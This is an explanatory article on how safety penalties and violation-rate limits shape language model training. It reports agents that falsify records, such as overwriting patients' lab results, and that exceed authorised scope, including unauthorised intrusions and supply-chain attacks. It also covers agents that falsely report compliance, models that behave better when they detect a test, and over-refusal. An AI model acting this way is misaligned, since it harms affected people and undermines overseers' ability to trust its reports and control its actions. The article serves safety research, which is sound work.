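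Even a million simulated conversations are too few to reliably detect the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples.

### How judge errors distort a low rate

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, 100,000 responses contain 100 violations. The judge flags 90 of them along with 999 acceptable responses. It therefore flags 1.09% of all responses, and only about 8% of those are violations.

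| True violation rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

The judge's flags therefore become less useful as training succeeds. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Let $V$ be the violation rate, $\rho$ the share of violations the judge catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The flagged rate is

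$$F = f + (\rho - f)V$$

If false alarms are random, the false-alarm rate $f$ stays constant, and the model can lower the flagged rate $F$ only by lowering the true violation rate $V$. The errors make training noisier but don't change its goal. But if the judge consistently flags one kind of acceptable answer, the model can also lower $F$ by avoiding those answers. At a true violation rate of 0.1%, about 92% of the penalised responses are acceptable, so training mostly suppresses acceptable answers.

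False alarms can do more harm under a rate limit than under a fixed penalty. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the judge would flag about 1% of responses even from a model that never broke the rule. If the developer sets a limit of 0.1%, the multiplier will keep rising until the model also stops giving most of the acceptable answers that the judge flags. A fixed penalty discourages the same answers, but its weight doesn't grow.

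In principle, the developer can correct the measured rate by solving the equation for $V$. In the example, this gives $(1.089\% - 1\%)/(90\% - 1\%)$, or 0.1%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the same calculation would give a negative violation rate. The correction therefore requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Reviewing the flags by hand is more practical, since reviewers would need to check only 1,089 of the 100,000 responses to find the 90 real violations. They would still miss the ten violations the judge didn't flag, about one in 10,000 of the remaining responses. To show with 95% confidence that violations among the unflagged responses are no more common than that, they would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no violations.

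The right balance between false alarms and misses also depends on how the developer uses the judge. About nine in ten of the continuations that Redwood's final classifier rejected were harmless. That was acceptable for a filter because the generator could produce another continuation, but using the same classifications as a training penalty would have taught the generator to avoid many harmless stories.

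### Evidence that a cost model reacted to trigger words

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples of systematic false alarms, in which the Safe RLHF cost model scored responses as unsafe although experts considered them safe. One response told a novelist that a character couldn't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. Another refused to help someone obtain government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. A penalty based on the score for that refusal would discourage the language model from explaining why it was refusing.

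The researchers also ran both cost models on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The older model, from Safe RLHF, classified only 94 responses as safe, while the researchers' new model classified 786 as safe. Experts agreed with 86 of the 94 and 714 of the 786, so the older model must have flagged at least 628 responses that experts confirmed as safe. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the older model scored 0.07, the new one 0.91, and human reviewers 0.89.

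This is strong evidence that the older cost model was unreliable on these prompts, but weaker evidence that trigger words were the cause. A better test would change only the suspected trigger word and keep the response's meaning the same. The 1,000 prompts came from the researchers' own test set, which may have suited their model. Dai and colleagues' cost model had agreed well with the safety labels on their own test data, so the same kind of model can do well on familiar data and poorly elsewhere.

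### Over-optimising a judge

Training can also make a judge less accurate by changing which responses it evaluates. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses to a prompt, and the judge has the same detection and false-alarm rates as before. Under the earlier formula for a fixed penalty, a penalty weight of $4.71\beta$ divides the probability of each flagged response by 111 relative to unflagged ones.

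| Type of response | Per 10,000, before | Per 10,000, after |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, flagged | 90 | 0.8 |
| Violation, missed | 10 | 10.2 |
| Acceptable, flagged | 99 | 0.9 |
| Acceptable, not flagged | 9,801 | 9,988 |

The flagged rate falls from 1.89% to 0.017%, but the true violation rate falls only to 0.11%. The judge's detection rate drops from 90% to about 7% because most of the remaining violations are ones it misses. Increasing the penalty further would barely reduce the true violation rate. A limit on flagged responses that led to the same penalty weight would produce the same model, so the problem affects both rate limits and penalties. In a real network, training against an imperfect detector can also teach the model to commit violations that go undetected.

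Researchers call this kind of problem over-optimisation. Beyond some point, better scores from a learned judge no longer mean better responses. This affects reward models as well as safety judges. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies rewards that combine several reward models, and uses constraints to stop training from pushing each model's score past the range where it is a useful guide to quality.

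Signed costs and yes-or-no counts can each reward a model for changes that barely improve safety, but in different ways. With a signed cost, a model can improve its average by finding responses that the cost model scores as extremely safe, even if they are no safer than ordinary ones. With a yes-or-no count, lowering a score that is already below the cut-off earns nothing, but moving a score from just above the cut-off to just below it removes a whole violation, even if the response is hardly any safer.

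For either method, the developer should measure the final violation rate with a judge that wasn't used in training, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. RePO's violation rate, for example, was much higher when judged by GPT-4o than by a cost model, although GPT-4o also judged responses to harder prompts.

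## What does each kind of training do to a deployed model's behaviour?

Users and outside testers, who usually can't see how a developer trained a model, can observe how often it breaks the rules, how serious its violations are, which prompts lead to them, and how often it refuses acceptable requests. The table shows how five training objectives should affect these outcomes, assuming the judge is accurate and training finds the best possible policy.

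| Objective | Frequency of violations | Severity | Prompts affected | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on violations | Falls as the weight rises, to a rate the developer learns afterwards | Mild and severe violations of a prompt fall equally | Mostly hard prompts | Safe answers keep their odds against refusals |
| Limit on the violation rate | At or below the limit | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
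| Graded penalty, zero for safe responses | Falls, but mild violations may remain common | Severe violations fall most | Mostly hard prompts | Same as above |
| Limit on average signed cost | Can stay high | Severe violations fall most | Very safe replies to some prompts offset violations on others | Can rise, because extra-safe replies lower the average |
| Ban on unsafe responses | Zero | None remain | None remain | Safe answers keep their odds against refusals |

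No developer is known to have trained the same frontier model once with a limit on its violation rate and once with a fixed penalty on the same violations. The available measurements of the four outcomes come from small models or from comparisons that changed several things at once.

A trained model can still violate its constraints more often than its limit allows, as the driving models did when they missed their 99% targets. The clearest result on severity is that OpenAI's safe-completion training left fewer serious violations among the unsafe responses. The measurements differ most from the table on over-refusal.

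### Violations and refusals in the same test

The most useful studies report violations and refusals together. Two of them used the XSTest prompts and included a Safe RLHF model for comparison. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, people judged responses from the Safe RLHF model and from a model trained with a fixed penalty above a cost threshold. Kim and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with SafeDPO, which excludes unsafe responses.

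| Study | Model | Failures on unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Safe RLHF | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty above a threshold | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

The fixed penalty more than halved the failures without adding refusals. The two models' refusals differed by only four of the 250 safe prompts, so they were about equally willing to answer. In the test on 1,000 prompts described earlier, experts also found similar shares of the responses they had confirmed as safe to be helpful, 93% for Safe RLHF and 94% for the fixed-penalty model. The new cost model, rather than the penalty, could explain these results.

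SafeDPO avoided failures at the cost of more refusals, as did the model trained on human safety ratings in OpenAI's work on Rule-Based Rewards.

Safe RLHF's refusal rate was 11.6% in one study and 3.2% in the other, a gap much larger than the difference between the two methods in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. The studies may have used different versions of the model or defined refusal differently. Figures from separate papers therefore can't be used to rank the methods, even when the prompts are the same.

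None of these models was trained with a limit on its violation rate, so the studies can't show whether such a limit causes more refusals than a penalty. A developer could also treat over-refusal as a yes-or-no event and limit it, for example to 2% of acceptable requests. The model would then need to meet both limits, and training would fail visibly if it couldn't.

### Why a rate met in training can change in use

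A violation rate is an average over prompts, and after release the users choose the prompts. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of its responses to easy prompts and 5% of its responses to hard ones. If hard prompts make up a share $h$ of the total, the overall rate is

$$V = 0.1\%\,(1-h) + 5\%\,h$$

The violation rate is 0.59% when 10% of the prompts are hard and 2.55% when 50% are. A developer with a 1% limit would approve the model if they tested it on the first mix and reject it if they tested it on the second. The rate crosses 1% when about 18% of the prompts are hard.

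A model trained with a fixed penalty has the same weakness. An adjustable weight responds to a change in the prompts only during training, so it offers no protection after release. Some users will also seek out the hard prompts. The model commits a violation on 5% of these, so a user who sends 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one violation, if each attempt is independent.

One option is to limit the violation rate separately for each group of prompts. If the rate is at most 1% in every group, the overall rate can't exceed 1% however users divide their requests among the groups. In the example, the violation rate on hard prompts would have to fall from 5% to 1%. Under the earlier formula for a fixed penalty, this means raising the weight on those prompts by about $1.65\beta$. If the rate on easy prompts stayed at 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.19% with 10% hard prompts and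 0.55% with 50%.

This protection covers only changes in the share of prompts that come from each group. If the hard group contains questions about poisons and explosives, and the model fails mainly on explosives, the group's violation rate rises when more users ask about explosives. Smaller groups reduce this problem but require more testing. Confirming a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 responses per group, so 50 groups would need about 150,000. The developer also has to decide what to do with prompts that fit no group, which may be the ones the model handles worst.

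Training can also make a model behave differently for different groups of users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The stricter boundary covers a wider range of information that has both harmless and harmful uses. This changes what counts as acceptable, without a stated violation rate. A person OpenAI flags by mistake would probably get more refusals.

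### A rule that changes

The rule can change as well as the prompts. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, studied this in a very small setting, a five-by-five grid of rooms that an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one without entering a danger zone. The agent learned the rule from examples of safe and unsafe routes by estimating the chance that each move from each room would break it. Training used a penalty with a fixed weight, subtracting half of that estimate from the reward. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers added a second danger zone.

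| Source of the rule | Violations per episode, before | Violations per episode, after | Safe arrivals, before | Safe arrivals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | 0.83 | 1.52 | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Written by hand | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| No rule | 1.76 | 2.59 | 16.1% | 18.9% |

The number of violations can exceed 1 because an agent can enter a danger zone several times in an episode. The learned rule gave the fewest violations both before and after the change, but the results varied so much over ten trials that its lead over the hand-written rule could be due to chance. Training continued after the change, with new example routes that took account of the second zone. The experiment therefore tested how well an agent relearns a rule, whereas a deployed model would have to cope with the change before anyone retrained it.

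Chua and colleagues also tried DistilBERT, a small language model, and with the learned rule it committed no violations before or after the change. But it reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes. A version with the hand-written rule did so in 90% and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations per episode. The spread of the results is consistent with two of the ten trials always succeeding and the other eight never succeeding. Most of the agents with a perfect safety record may therefore have avoided violations by failing to finish, much as a language model could by refusing every request.

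### When a violation is an action

An agent can break a rule by deleting a file, sending a payment or changing a record. Breaking the rule may also be the easiest way to finish its task, so the task reward pulls directly against the penalty. Suppose that violating episodes earn $\Delta$ more reward than safe ones. If we treat the whole episode as one response, the formula for the best policy under a fixed penalty gives

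$$\text{odds of a violation} = \text{odds under the reference policy} \times e^{(\Delta-\lambda)/\beta}$$

With a penalty weight of 2 and $\beta = 0.2$, training cuts the odds of a violation to less than 1% of their original value if violating the constraint earns an extra reward of 1, but multiplies them by about 148 if it earns an extra 3. A weight that works on routine tasks can therefore fail badly on tasks where violations earn more. A limit on the average violation rate would force the weight up only if those tasks were common enough in training to affect the average.

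*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios built around this conflict. Each gives an agent a role with rules, a task on a simulated computer, and a performance target that is hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, treated the other 25 patients' lab results as possible data-entry errors and overwrote them with passing values.

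Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Scores that a model gave its own runs didn't count. In the current version of the benchmark, the violation rates of 12 models range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 are at 25% or higher. Li and colleagues calculate that, with a sample of only 40, Claude Opus 4.7's true failure rate on scenarios of this kind could be as high as 8.8%.

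Some models rank differently on violation frequency than on average severity. Llama 4 Maverick committed violations in 16.2% of runs, fewer than GPT-5.5's 21.2%, but its average severity score was more than twice as high, at 1.68 compared with 0.71. Even if all of Llama's violations had scored the maximum of 5, they would account for only about 0.8 of its average. More than half of the average must therefore come from runs that scored below 3, a range that includes negligence.

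The violations were also concentrated in particular settings. In two of the scenarios, an agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. The agent committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, compared with 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. The agent had almost the same tools and options in both scenarios, but a developer who tested only the grant scenario would have badly underestimated the problem.

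Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario. In one they demanded that the agent reach the target, and in the other they only mentioned that reaching it would be good. Across the 12 models, 50 scenario pairs had a violation only in the version with the demand and 30 only in the milder version, so removing direct orders from the prompts would not remove the conflict.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents should treat rules as limits on which plans are available, instead of as penalties to trade against task reward. This is the closest they come to recommending one kind of training, but their benchmark doesn't test the idea. They say their results can't support causal claims about training or estimates of how often deployed agents break rules. Their recommendation is also stricter than an ordinary limit on the violation rate, which still allows some violations.

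### Where the agent finds the rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a rule less reliably when they have to read it in a document. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. The user states the rule in one version, while in another it appears in an internal document that the task tells the agent to consult.

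Each agent ran with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the agent was told to keep working until the task was complete and received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The table gives the average violation rates of 12 open models.

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

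Suppose a developer trained an agent on rules stated by users, and the agent's violation rate under pressure met a 10% limit. If these averages applied to the agent, its violation rate would be more than four times the limit when the rules appeared in documents instead. The position of the rules matters here as much as the mix of easy and hard prompts did in the earlier example. One way to address this would be to set a separate limit for each position.

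The agents had usually read the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before 87 of 98 violations. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their justification.

This evidence avoids some of the judge errors discussed earlier, because a program checks whether the protected payment, file or setting changed. The benchmark also includes versions without the rule, to detect agents that are too cautious. gpt-oss-20b often used no work tools and acted less often than any other model in these versions, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to attempt the task.

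The averages also hide very large differences between models. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to persist, GLM 5.3 committed violations in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. As in the other benchmark, these models differ in far more than their safety training, so the gap can't be attributed to a penalty or a limit. Lee and colleagues created persistence through prompts and didn't test models that had learned it in training.

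Developers who rely on an agent's own reports to count violations would miss many of them. Lee and colleagues examined 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B and found that the model's final report falsely claimed compliance in 12 cases. Training on such reports could also reward an agent for hiding what it did.

### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on an attempt to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. They trained OpenAI reasoning models to consider written principles against such behaviour before acting. The trained models took covert actions much less often in the tests, but didn't stop entirely. They also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions less likely.

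A model's measured violation rate can fall while its behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and never does so when it detects a test. If it detects 20% of tests, its measured violation rate is 8%. If it later learns to detect 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%.

If every training example looks like a test, a model can meet a limit on its violation rate, or avoid a fixed penalty, by behaving well only in situations that look like tests. To interpret a fall in the measured violation rate, a developer needs to know how often the model recognised that it was being tested before and after training, including when it didn't mention this in its reasoning.

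### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much a measured rate can depend on the test. OpenAI designed one of them after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

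The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software the target uses. In some runs, the model continued after reading that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

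The rates were measured on different sets of tasks, so these results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in the institute's tests, and the institute warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. A model that treats a simulated attack as harmless might be more careful with a real one. Recognising a test could also make a model look safer than it is, if the test is obviously checking for good behaviour.

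OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, six days after publishing it. The company wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two problems in the company's internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and it didn't always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either.

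The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that always continues will sometimes exceed its authority, but if it stops at every obstacle, it won't finish the work. This is much like the trade-off between violations and over-refusal in a chatbot.

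In this case, OpenAI based its release decision on the model's observed behaviour. The accounts of the decision include no violation rate or numerical cut-off, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or check a later version against the same standard. They also don't include the training objective, so the decision isn't evidence for or against penalties or rate limits as training methods. It does show that a developer can enforce a requirement at release, whatever the training objective.

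OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company had paused training of its most capable systems in the meantime and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. It had paused training after test versions of its models reached outside platforms.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, even though inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Because these findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, they don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also saw more signs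 that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, so the similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves like GPT-6 Astra in use.
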